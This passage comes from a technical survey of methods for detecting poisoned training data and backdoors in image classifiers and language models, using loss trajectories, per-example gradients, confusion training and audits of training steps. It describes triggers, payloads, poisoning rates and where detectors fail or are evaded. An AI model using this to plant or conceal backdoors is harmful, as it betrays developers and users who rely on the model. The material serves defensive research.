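A method called Telltale gets much lower false-positive rates without a trusted set. Gao, Peng and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* They too found the low-loss rule unreliable. The poison had a lower loss than clean data throughout training when a patch trigger worked on every class of picture, but often a higher one when the trigger worked on only one class. Narcissus poison always had a higher loss in their tests, whereas Alex and colleagues saw its loss cross that of clean data after ten epochs. The two teams used different networks and training settings, so the loss for a given attack evidently doesn't follow a fixed trajectory.

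Telltale trains the model until its validation loss levels off, continues for some further epochs, and keeps only the losses from those further epochs, where poisoned and clean trajectories differ more. In one run these were epochs 93 to 120. A small neural network then compresses each trajectory to reduce noise. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, turns the compressed trajectory into a set of amplitudes and phases. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar amplitudes and phases and treats outliers as suspect. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, which helps when the dataset may be entirely clean.

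On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, Telltale flagged 99.90% of the poisoned pictures and 0.17% of the clean ones. That is about 500 poisoned pictures and 84 clean ones, a precision of about 86%. For Narcissus, with a 0.05% poisoning rate, recall was 96% and the false-positive rate was 0.61%. Telltale caught 24 of the 25 poisoned pictures but also flagged about 300 clean ones, so its precision was only about 7%. Either result would be useful for cleaning a dataset, since losing 300 pictures out of 50,000 hardly matters.

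The flags are weaker as evidence of an attack. When Gao and colleagues ran Telltale on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, it flagged 1.24% of the pictures, or about 620, slightly more than it flagged in the dataset with the patch trigger. A tight cluster among the flagged pictures might be better evidence of an attack than their number.

Without the Fourier transform, Telltale's recall fell to 83.30% and its false-positive rate rose to 40.10%, but it isn't obvious why the transform helps. The transform alone preserves the relative distances between points, so the gain must come from the split into amplitude and phase, or from how well the clustering settings suit the new scale. Telltale also applies the transform after the compression step, whose outputs need not be in order of time, so the frequencies are hard to interpret as fluctuations in the loss.

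Telltale also worked beyond image classification. It detected 99.42% of the poisoned examples in a set of film reviews and 97.32% in a set of spoken commands, with false-positive rates below 0.2%. It detected all of them in a set of face photographs used for estimating age. It also detected 95.33% of the poisoned examples from one attack designed to evade a different family of detectors.

### Text classifiers

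He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, worked with text and used training dynamics only to find a few poisoned examples, from which a second method could find the rest. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for three epochs on each of four classification datasets of about 12,000 to 108,000 examples. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting offensive tweets. In the main experiments, 20% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a pattern of substituted synonyms.

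For each example, SEEP averages 1/(1 − p) over the epochs, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This exaggerates differences near certainty, since a p of 0.99 gives 100 and a p of 0.9999 gives 10,000. The 1% of examples with the highest averages become seeds. SEEP then adds each seed's five nearest neighbours in the model's final hidden layer, and repeats this with the new examples until they no longer resemble the seeds.

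On the film reviews, SEEP missed an average of 2.41% of the poison and discarded 2.95% of the clean text. Retraining on the remaining text cut the average attack success rate from 98.4% to 12.3%. It also cut the rate for the synonym trigger on the larger models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B from about 98% to 17–18%. On the offensive tweets, the average rate after retraining was still 50.4%, but even an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's preferred answer on between a third and just over half of the triggered tweets.

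When He and colleagues discarded the same number of film reviews using training dynamics alone, attacks with an inserted sentence almost disappeared, but the synonym attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time. The model probably needed more training to connect that trigger with its label. The method is also sensitive to how the seeds are chosen. With a plain average of p instead of 1/(1 − p), a few clean examples ended up among the seeds, and on one dataset the search then discarded 88% of the clean text.

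Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on a pure sample in the same way, and in these experiments it tended either to work completely or to fail. On a set of news articles, it reduced the success rate of two attacks to zero and left the other two above 99%. SEEP needs no trusted set, but He and colleagues chose its settings using an attack they had planted themselves. A defender could not be sure that those settings would suit an unknown attack.

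### Clean examples with the same trajectories

A model can be slow to learn an example because the example is rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, BaDLoss discarded 25.5% of the clean pictures in the most common classes (about 1,300 pictures each on average) and 52.5% of those in the rarest (about 140 each). Telltale flagged far fewer clean pictures. Gao and colleagues examined these pictures for two of the attacks, and in both cases the model misclassified about 59% of them.

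Suppose that a mislabelled picture in the small case above has losses of 2.3, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.1. Its distance from the clean probe is 1.17. A duplicated picture, which appears several times in every epoch, might have losses of 2.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, for a distance of 1.03. Both are further from the clean probe than the slow poison is, so both would be discarded before it.

A more varied trusted set can reduce false alarms, but it can also make poison harder to detect. If the defender adds a hard but clean probe with losses of 2.3, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1, the mislabelled picture is only 0.28 from its nearest probe and looks much more ordinary. However, the slow poison is then 0.17 from its nearest probe, so it looks even more ordinary than the mislabelled picture.

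How quickly the loss falls under a controlled change in training can help separate poisoned examples from hard clean ones. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts with ten trusted pictures per class and at first uses only their labels. It then gradually adds the labelled pictures with the lowest loss and ignores the labels of the rest. A low loss marks clean data, because a model that has learned about frogs only from clean pictures will give a high loss to a frog labelled "aeroplane". Hard clean pictures also have high losses, so the method copies the model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset, labels included. With a patch trigger, the loss on poisoned pictures dropped almost to zero, while the loss on hard clean pictures fell much less. This again relies on the trigger being easy to learn,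 so the method could still miss poison that the model learns slowly.

Some of these mistakes do more harm than others. Removing mislabelled pictures probably helps the model, and developers can remove exact duplicates before training anyway. Losing rare examples is worse, because the model has few others from which to learn the same thing. Alex and colleagues suggest including probes from every class, which is feasible for 43 kinds of traffic sign but much harder for web text, because nobody has a complete list of its kinds.

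### Language models that see each document once

None of these experiments trained a language model in a single pass, although developers usually train on most of a pretraining corpus only once. In a single pass, the training record has only one loss for each document, measured before the model has learned anything from that document. BaDLoss needs repeated measurements, and Telltale needs many epochs after the loss has levelled off.

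A developer with saved checkpoints could construct trajectories after training by measuring each document's loss at every checkpoint. Storage would not be an obstacle, since BaDLoss needed only 72 megabytes for the full ImageNet, but computation could be. Alex and colleagues estimate that computing a loss without updating the weights takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data, so measuring every document at ten checkpoints would take more than three times as much as the original training run. Measuring a random 1% of the documents would reduce this to about 3% of the original run, but if the attacker had planted 250 documents, the sample would include only two or three of them.

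The losses that training already computes may still contain a pattern across documents. If the payload is always the same command, later poisoned documents should have a lower loss on those tokens than earlier ones. A document's average loss would mostly hide this. In a document of 1,000 tokens with a payload of 20, a fall in the payload's loss from 3 to 0 per token lowers the average by only 0.06, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between web pages. To see the pattern, the developer would have to keep the loss of every token and know which documents belong together. Per-example gradients might help group them, because documents that teach the same backdoor should push the weights in similar directions.

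Some payloads also differ from those in image classifiers, where the trigger determines the label and the loss can therefore fall to zero. When the payload is random gibberish, the loss on it stays high throughout training, however well the model learns to produce gibberish. A rule that flags low-loss examples would miss these documents. Searching for extremely high losses would find them, but it would also flag any encoded data and corrupted text in the corpus.

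Fine-tuning is a more promising setting, because the datasets are small and developers often train on them for several epochs. SEEP used only three epochs, which shows that even a short trajectory can contain a useful signal. But each of its examples had a single label, with at most four to choose from. In a chat dataset, the model learns whole answers, and some clean answers are much harder to predict than others. The model soon predicts stock refusals almost perfectly, but it never predicts original prose that well. A defender would probably have to compare each answer with trusted answers of the same kind.

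## Gradients of individual examples

Two training examples can have the same loss but push a model's weights in quite different directions. Suppose one picture of a frog is labelled "aeroplane" because of a clerical mistake, and another because an attacker added a trigger patch and changed the label. Both may start at a loss of 2.3, but the gradient of the triggered frog should resemble the gradients of all the other pictures with the patch, while the accidentally mislabelled frog belongs to no such group. Loss measures only how wrong the model is, so a shared gradient direction might reveal poison even when the losses look ordinary.

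### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Suppose that a model gives a strange answer and its developer wants to know which training examples are responsible. A training step on example i alone changes the weights by −η gᵢ. To a first approximation, this step changes the loss on the strange answer by −η (gᵢ · g), where g is the gradient of the loss on that answer and the dot is an inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). A large positive inner product means that training on example i made the strange answer more likely. Adding up these contributions over the saved checkpoints gives an estimate of the example's influence:

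influence of i = sum over checkpoints of (η / B) × (gᵢ · g)

The developer recomputes both gradients at every checkpoint. The older influence function uses only the final weights. It estimates how the loss on the answer would change if the developer had left example i out of training. Computing this estimate requires the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which takes a lot of computation to approximate.

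Both estimates are poor at finding poison. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traced the problem to examples that the model has learned well. By the chain rule, an example's gradient has the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output as a factor. If the model gives the example's label a probability p, this derivative is p − 1 for that label's score. It is −0.5 when p is 0.5 and −0.0001 when p is 0.9999. The gradient of a well-learned example is therefore tiny, and the example seems to have almost no influence. Low loss thus makes poison harder to find with these estimates, although it helps reveal some poison in image classifiers.

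Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The trained networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, because a network trained without them labels handwritten digits almost at random. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked the 150 zeros among the five most influential examples.

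Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the inner product into a cosine:

score of i = sum over checkpoints of (η / B) × (gᵢ · g) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, in a model with two weights, a strange answer might have the gradient (1, 0).

| Training example | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Length | Cosine |
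|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (10, 30) | 10 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| Poisoned | (0.5, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The clean example's raw score is 20 times the poisoned example's, because at this checkpoint a step on the clean example would lower the loss on the strange answer 20 times as much. But most of the clean gradient points in other directions, while the poisoned gradient points almost entirely toward the strange answer. The poisoned gradient is short only because the model has already learned the same thing from the other poisoned examples. The renormalised score does not predict the change in loss, but it is better at finding a group of examples that push the model toward the same behaviour.

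Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the score on two backdoors and two targeted poisoning attacks. They started from one input on which the attack worked, removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained, repeating this until the model stopped giving the attacker's answer. In a set of about 67,000 film-review excerpts, 50 of them poisoned, this removed 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean text (about 13 excerpts). With an image backdoor at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, it removed 87.6% of the poison and 0.5% of the clean pictures. The defence used only one triggered picture, but the attack success rate on others fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

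Using several checkpoints improves detection. In one of the targeted attacks on an image classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.89 with several checkpoints and 0.68 with only the final one. The gain was smaller for the film reviews, where the area was already between 0.89 and 0.99 with only the final checkpoint.

### Starting without a suspicious answer

This method is precise, but the developer must already have an input that sets off the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd partly relax this requirement by scoring every training example's influence on each of a batch of test inputs. An ordinary input usually has many weak influences and few strong ones, while an attacked input has an unusually large number of very strong ones. They therefore rank the inputs by how extreme their κ-th highest score is, with κ set in advance. The ranking was nearly perfect for both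 backdoors but less reliable with very little poison. On the speech recordings, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.96 with 30 poisoned recordings in a class to 0.80 with ten.

However, the batch must still contain a triggered input, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write one. The developer may have one in the usage logs if the attacker has already used the backdoor or a user has complained about a bizarre answer. The method is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to clearing a model for release.

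Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to work poorly if there are fewer than κ poisoned examples, or if poison makes up about 10% of the data and no longer stands out. In their tests, poison designed to evade the method lowered its detection scores by less than 10%.

### The spread of directions within a class

Training examples can also be compared with one another, which removes the need for a triggered input. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers, using the gradient of a class's score with respect to the network's activations (its internal signals) instead of its weights. This gradient shows which internal features would raise the score for a given picture. In a clean class, the gradients point in similar directions. They are more spread out in the attacker's target class, which contains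 both real members and triggered pictures of other things, because the network uses different features to give the two groups the same label.

The defender trains a model on the suspect data and picks a trusted image from each class as a reference. The defender then measures the angle between each training image's activation gradient and that of the reference for its class. If the angles in one class are spread far more widely than in a typical class, that class is probably the target. Within that class, the defender repeatedly removes the images whose gradients point furthest from the reference, and stops where the distribution of the remaining ones is most stable. The defender does this at the layer where the target class stands out most.

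Yuan and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at a poisoning rate of 10%. Average recall was 96.66% and the average false-positive rate was 0.17%, which gives a precision of about 98% at 10% poisoning. In the same tests, a low-loss rule had a recall of 43.45% and a false-positive rate of 7.06%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, recall was still around 90% for most attacks. One trusted image per class was often enough, though using more reduced false positives.

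The class comparison assumes that most classes are clean, so Yuan and colleagues had to use a fixed cut-off for the spread when an attack targeted every class at once. A more basic difficulty is that language models have no obvious counterpart to a target class, because the label at each position is one of tens of thousands of tokens and a payload may be a whole paragraph.

### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid classes and comparisons altogether. They score each example in a fine-tuning set on its own, before fine-tuning begins, using the gradient of the model's output layer. This layer is the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For an example with T tokens, its gradient is

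G = (p₁ − y₁)h₁ᵀ + (p₂ − y₂)h₂ᵀ + … + (p_T − y_T)h_Tᵀ

where, at each position, h is the internal state, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the rest. Every term is a matrix with a single direction. The singular values of G measure how strongly the sum extends along each of its independent directions.

To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns of G and computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. It converts them into shares, qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆), and calculates their normalised entropy:

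entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q₁₆ log q₁₆) / log 16

The entropy is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally across all 16. In a smaller example with four singular values, 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.68, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have higher entropy than clean ones. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, while the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload from a poisoned one. If the smoothed distribution of scores has two peaks, GradSentry sets its threshold at the lowest point between them and discards every example above it. Otherwise it uses a threshold of 0.7. No fixed threshold is best in every case, since the best value ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across language models and was about 0.82 for one dataset.

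The main tests of GradSentry used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and four question-answering datasets with between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples each. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data. The four triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words scattered over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the remaining examples was zero. Recall stayed at 100% at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

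Precision varied more. Zhao and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which was above 97% on three of the datasets but only 70–73% on WebQA, a set of web-search questions. When they tested poison designed to escape GradSentry, recall was again 100% and F1 on WebQA was about 72%, so the low F1 comes from the dataset and not from the attacker's adaptation.

When recall is 100%, precision is F1 / (2 − F1), so an F1 of 72% means a precision of about 56%. WebQA had 340 poisoned examples, so GradSentry must have flagged about 600 examples and discarded roughly 260 clean ones, or 9% of the clean data. The resulting models' accuracy differed from that of undefended models by less than two percentage points. But if the poisoning rate were 1% and the false-positive rate stayed the same, only about one in ten flagged examples would be poisoned.

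The number of flagged examples can also be evidence of an attack. GradSentry flagged three of 5,000 examples in an unpoisoned copy of FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 500 when 10% of the examples were poisoned. But it also flagged about 360 examples in an unpoisoned copy of WebQA, so a developer who saw that many flags there could not tell whether the dataset was clean or contained a little poison.

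The high entropy scores that Zhao and colleagues report may reflect a long and surprising ending more than a backdoor. All four attacks used the same payload, a sentence added after the correct answer that invites the user to click a malicious link. G has one term per token, and a short answer, such as a person's name, has few tokens for the model to get wrong. An unexpected sentence adds many more terms, which would probably spread the gradient over more directions even without a trigger. Adding equally long and surprising endings to some clean examples would test this. If length is the main cause, a payload of one insecure line in a long program would stand out much less.

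### Clustering gradients by frequency

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), from the same university, introduced GraCeFul, the main earlier method of this kind for generative language models. GraCeFul starts from the same output-layer gradient but compares examples with each other. It uses a cosine transform to rewrite each gradient matrix as a sum of waves and keeps the slowest-varying 1/64 of them. It then compresses what remains to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters by the cosine similarity of those numbers, and discards the smaller cluster.

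Zhao and colleagues ran both methods on the same data. The ranges below cover their four triggers at a poisoning rate of 10%, and the last two columns show how much of an unpoisoned dataset each method kept.

| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | Clean set kept, GraCeFul | Clean set kept, GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 94–95% | 100% | 70–73% | 52.5% | 89.4% |
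| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 100% | 97–98% | 91.7% | 99.4% |

GraCeFul is the more precise filter when there are many poisoned examples. On WebQA it missed up to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples but discarded practically no clean ones, and the attack success rate still fell to zero. However, GraCeFul always makes two clusters and discards one, so it threw away nearly half of the WebQA data when none of it was poisoned. It would also keep the wrong cluster if most of the data were poisoned. GradSentry is safer for a developer who doesn't know whether there has been an attack.

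The theory behind GraCeFul is less well supported than its results. It builds on *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024), which found that backdoors tend to have lower frequencies than clean behaviour. In that paper, frequency means how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes, so a backdoor that maps many different inputs to one output is low-frequency. GraCeFul applies its transform to the rows and columns of a gradient matrix, whose order depends on how the vocabulary and the internal units happen to be numbered. A low frequency across that ordering has no clear connection to a simple mapping from inputs to outputs. GraCeFul's separation of poisoned from clean examples may come more from the output-layer gradients themselves than from their frequencies.

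### The cost of storing and comparing gradients

At two bytes per number, the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model for one example takes up about 14 gigabytes, and the gradients for 5,000 examples take up about 70 terabytes. Storing only the gradients of the output layer, which has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, reduces the total to 1.3 terabytes. GraCeFul keeps 1/64 of that, or about 20 gigabytes, before its final compression. GradSentry stores a single number per example and computes it in 20 to 50 milliseconds.

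Influence estimates take more computation because they need gradients at several checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd took almost eight hours on one old graphics card to analyse a single film review with a model of 125 million parameters. Analysing five reviews together cut this to about two and a half hours each. For many inputs, they suggest ranking them roughly with one checkpoint first, then using all the checkpoints for the most suspicious tenth.

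Using gradients from only one layer saves time, but the choice of layer matters. GradSentry worked almost as well with the last layers of Llama-2-7B as with the output layer. With middle layers, its F1 was often about 18%, the same as flagging every example. Wu and colleagues also got poor results with gradients from the first layer, which left attack success rates of 60–99%.

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, by contrast, the estimator that used only the last layer was the fastest and the least accurate, partly because it used only the weights from the end of training and was still biased towards examples with a high loss. The payload may matter too. In an image classifier, the payload is an ordinary class label, so the output layer may have little to distinguish it from the label of a clean example. The malicious link was unlike anything else in the question-answering data, so it seems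 risky to assume that the output layer would be as informative about a payload that resembles normal text.

A random projection keeps information from every layer in less space. The developer multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to shrink it to, say, 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two shrunken gradients differs from the original by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which is negligible compared with the gap between 0.32 and 0.995 in the example above. Random projection therefore suits methods based on cosines, such as renormalised influence, but not GradSentry, because projecting the whole gradient doesn't preserve the singular values of the output-layer matrix.

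### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The lowest poisoning rate in these experiments was 0.07%, in the film reviews, and GradSentry was not tested below 1%. These tests don't cover all the rates at which attacks work, even in fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned language models, notes that attacks often succeed by poisoning less than 1% of the data. The gap is much larger in pretraining. The 250 documents that backdoored the 13-billion-parameter model made up a share of its training data more than 400 times smaller than the poisoned share of the film reviews.

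That model's training data would be about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. If GradSentry found all 250 poisoned documents and kept its best false-positive rate, the 0.06% from the trivia questions, it would also flag about 93,000 clean ones. Fewer than three flags in a thousand would be correct, but the developer could delete every flagged document and lose almost none of the training data. At the false-positive rate from WebQA, the developer would lose 16 million clean documents.

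Web text is far more varied than trivia questions, so the higher rate seems the better guess, and even that may be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues say that pretraining needs further study. Their argument also relies on the model having already learned the language and much of the task. At the start of pretraining, the weights are random and clean text has no established directions to reinforce, so the developer would have to score the documents with a partly trained checkpoint. Scoring every document once would take little more compute than measuring its loss, because the output-layer gradient needs almost no backward pass.

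Renormalised influence may carry over better. It depends on having enough poisoned examples whose gradients point in the same direction, and the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. Storing a projected gradient of 4,096 numbers for each of the corpus's 155 million documents would take about 1.3 terabytes per checkpoint. Projection error alone would give a few unrelated documents a cosine of nearly 0.1 with the gradient of the strange answer, so the poisoned documents would need a higher cosine to stand out. The developer would still need a triggered input to compare the documents with.

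These methods are awkward to test because some backdoors have no visible effect until after pretraining. Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that switches from English to German in their Pythia experiments, partly because researchers can judge a harmful-behaviour backdoor only after alignment training. *Gaperon* (2025) offers a more convenient test. It describes a family of English-French language models with harmless language-switching triggers deliberately hidden in their pretraining data, where each poisoned text appears only once. Researchers could use these models to measure how well a gradient method finds known poison in web text used only once in training.

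## Intervening in training to expose a backdoor

In most of the loss and gradient methods described so far, the developer trains on the suspect data as usual, then looks for differences the attack has left. A developer who holds the data can also change the training run, or repeat part of it, so that a backdoor behaves differently from ordinary learning. Anti-Backdoor Learning did this on a small scale by pushing low losses back up.

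Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should make much more use of their control over training. An attacker can't affect what happens to a poisoned dataset after handing it over, while the defender can train any number of models on it in any way. A model trained to help find the poisoned examples doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it treats them differently from clean ones.

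There is good evidence that a model trained in the usual way can be poor at checking its own training data. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes 3% of the labels but no images. They compared each image's label with the labels of the most similar images. For a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, the AUROC was only 0.546 when they measured similarity with the poisoned model's own features, but 0.967 with features from a public image model that was not trained on the labels. They also found that a detector with a higher AUROC can leave a more dangerous model after retraining, so attack success after retraining is the better measure of a filter.

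### Confusion Training

Qi and colleagues' method, Confusion Training, makes ordinary patterns impossible to learn and then looks for examples that the model still fits. The defender needs a trusted set of images, 2,000 by default for CIFAR-10. The images don't need labels, because a model trained on the suspect data can label them accurately enough.

The defender first trains a model on the suspect dataset as usual, which installs the backdoor if there is one. Training then continues for 6,000 steps, with two batches in each step. One batch comes from the suspect dataset and keeps its labels. The other, the confusion batch, comes from the trusted set, and every picture in it gets a random wrong label. The loss is

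loss = (loss on suspect batch + 19 × loss on confusion batch) / 20

The wrong labels change at every step, so the model can't memorise them. A trusted picture of a frog may be labelled a ship at one step and a horse at the next, and the model soon loses its ability to recognise frogs. But no trusted picture contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and the target class.

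The defender now ranks the whole suspect dataset by loss, keeps the half with the lowest loss, and repeats the procedure with a new model trained on that half. Later rounds keep 20%, 4%, 2% and finally 1% of the dataset. If 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures are poisoned and none are discarded, their share grows from 0.3% to 30% by the sixth and last round. The defender then looks for classes whose pictures form two distinct groups in the model's internal representation, one of pictures that the model fits and one of pictures that it doesn't. Within those classes, the defender flags every picture whose label the model still predicts.

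Qi and colleagues tried 14 types of attack, though not every attack on every dataset. They used four datasets, CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet and Ember, the last of which is a collection of features from 600,000 Windows programs for training malware detectors. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, average recall was at least 94% for every attack, and the false-positive rate was at most 3.5%. After they retrained on the remaining pictures, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. Each of the 14 defences they ran for comparison left at least one attack with a success rate above 20%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for instance, stopped a patch trigger fairly well at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but left five other attacks on CIFAR-10 with success rates above 95%.

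The method was most precise on ImageNet, the largest image dataset. With 1% of the pictures poisoned, recall was at least 99.5% and the false-positive rate was 0.1%, so about nine in ten flagged pictures were poisoned. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean pictures are harder for a model to memorise when there are more of them and the task is more complicated. On Ember, recall was above 99% and the false-positive rate was 3%.

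As with the loss-based filters, the number of flagged pictures is weak evidence of whether there was an attack. Confusion Training flagged about 1,100 pictures in an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. When 150 pictures contained a patch trigger, it flagged all 150 and about 500 clean ones, fewer in total than in the unpoisoned copy.

Shrinking the trusted set from 2,000 pictures to 250 made detection less accurate. The false-positive rate reached 21% for one attack, and recall fell to 84% for another. Retrained models still had an accuracy above 91%, because a model can be trained on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the pictures removed without losing much accuracy. Two of the four networks that Qi and colleagues tried often failed, probably because they were harder to train. The six rounds together took about twice as long as ordinary training, not counting the final model.

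Qi and colleagues also tested attacks chosen to strain the method's assumptions, and recall stayed above 83%. Confusion Training did less well when Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SAGE* against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 1% of the training set. It cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 10%, but the other three attacks still succeeded 57%, 76% and 81% of the time. Han and colleagues' own method lowered those three rates to between 27% and 46%, but it used 20 pictures known to be clean and two known to be poisoned, and a defender is unlikely to have any confirmed poisoned pictures before an incident.

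Confusion Training defends against attackers who contribute poisoned data. It doesn't defend against a dishonest trainer, who could skip the procedure, or an attacker who edits the model's weights without touching the data. The defender has to run the training and hold a trusted set that the attacker hasn't poisoned. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which five other defences that use trusted sets failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. Confusion Training may also miss attacks that change only labels, because their training images contain no trigger for the model to keep fitting.

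None of these experiments applied Confusion Training to a generative language model. Such a model has no single target class to look for, and repeating a large pretraining run would cost far too much. Qi and colleagues suggest using a small model to clean the data for a large one, and did so successfully on ImageNet. This could be riskier with language models. The command-line agent backdoor described earlier was much weaker in a 0.6-billion-parameter model than in a 4-billion-parameter one, so a small model might never learn the poison it was supposed to expose.

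Training on a suspicious subset can mislead a developer in a similar way. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a set of poisoned examples may fail to install a backdoor by itself but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learns to produce the payload only when the trigger is present. A developer who trained on the suspicious examples alone and found no backdoor would learn little about whether the full dataset would install one. Confusion Training may be less prone to this problem because it depends on whether the model fits the poisoned examples, not on whether the backdoor works.

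### Mislabelling data for a finished model

A defender can use the same method on a finished model without having its training data. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a copy of a backdoored image classifier on a few deliberately mislabelled clean images, using a small step size. The copy lost its ability to do the ordinary task but kept the backdoor. If the original and the copy give a new image the same label, the image probably contains the trigger. The full detector also uses another copy, fine-tuned on correct labels. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, it detected more than 97% of triggered images with a false-positive rate below 1%.

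This needs no honest training record, so it can work against all three kinds of attacker. But it flags triggered inputs when they arrive, so a defender who has only clean pictures can't use it to find a backdoor. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) describes a more direct sign, which is that a backdoored classifier tends to give every input the attacker's target label after such unlearning. Both methods assume that the backdoor is largely independent of the ordinary task. The amount of forgetting also matters, since *Selective Amnesia* (2022) uses a more drastic forgetting task, followed by retraining on clean data, to remove backdoors.

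### Repeating each training step

Mislabelling can expose a backdoor in a finished model, but it can't reveal that an employee trained on one batch and reported another. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for that case, Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor repeats the trainer's updates one at a time.

Trainer and auditor start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one update, then hands over the new weights along with the batch, the optimiser settings, the random seeds and the details of the hardware. The auditor repeats the update on the declared batch but changes only the last layer, or the last few, and freezes the rest. The auditor accepts the trainer's update if

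‖auditor's last layers − trainer's last layers‖ < ε

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. To set ε, the auditor repeats honest updates, measures how far apart the results land, and takes a quantile of those distances.

Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the comparison over a single update. The trainer and the auditor compute gradients from the same starting weights, so an honest trainer's last layer should match the auditor's apart from rounding errors. Over several updates, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, so even an honest trainer's last layer diverges from the auditor's. On Llama-3.2-1B, detection got worse as the number of updates between checks rose from one to four.

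In the simplest form of training, replacing k of the B declared examples shifts the new weights by

(η / B) × (sum of the k replaced gradients − sum of the k secret ones)

The shift is roughly proportional to k/B, the secretly poisoned share of the batch. If the two computers produced identical numbers from the same data, even one secret example would be detectable. In practice, the smallest detectable share depends on how much honest runs differ from each other.

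Seddik and colleagues measured this on four small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Falcon-3-1B, and Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. One payload made the model refuse harmless requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. When the auditor checked only the last layer, poison in 10% of the batch made the distance clearly larger than in honest runs for three of the models. Llama needed 50%, though checking more layers made lower rates detectable. A check took as little as a third of the time a training step took. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned updates, the distance was more than three times as large as for one poisoned update.

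At the 10% rate, the refusal payload appeared on 16% to 56% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and on 6% to 11% of prompts without the trigger. The harmful-compliance payload barely depended on the trigger. Even with poison in 75% of the batch, Llama complied 59% of the time with the trigger and 57% without it.

A floor of 10% is high compared with the poisoning rates at which other experiments, described earlier, installed working backdoors.

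| Attack | Average poisoned share of a batch | Distance below the 10% floor |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, 50–90 examples in 1,000 | 5–9% | Up to 2 times |
| German answers, 50–90 examples in 100,000 | 0.05–0.09% | 110–200 times |
| Agent backdoor, main pretraining experiment | 0.1% | 100 times |
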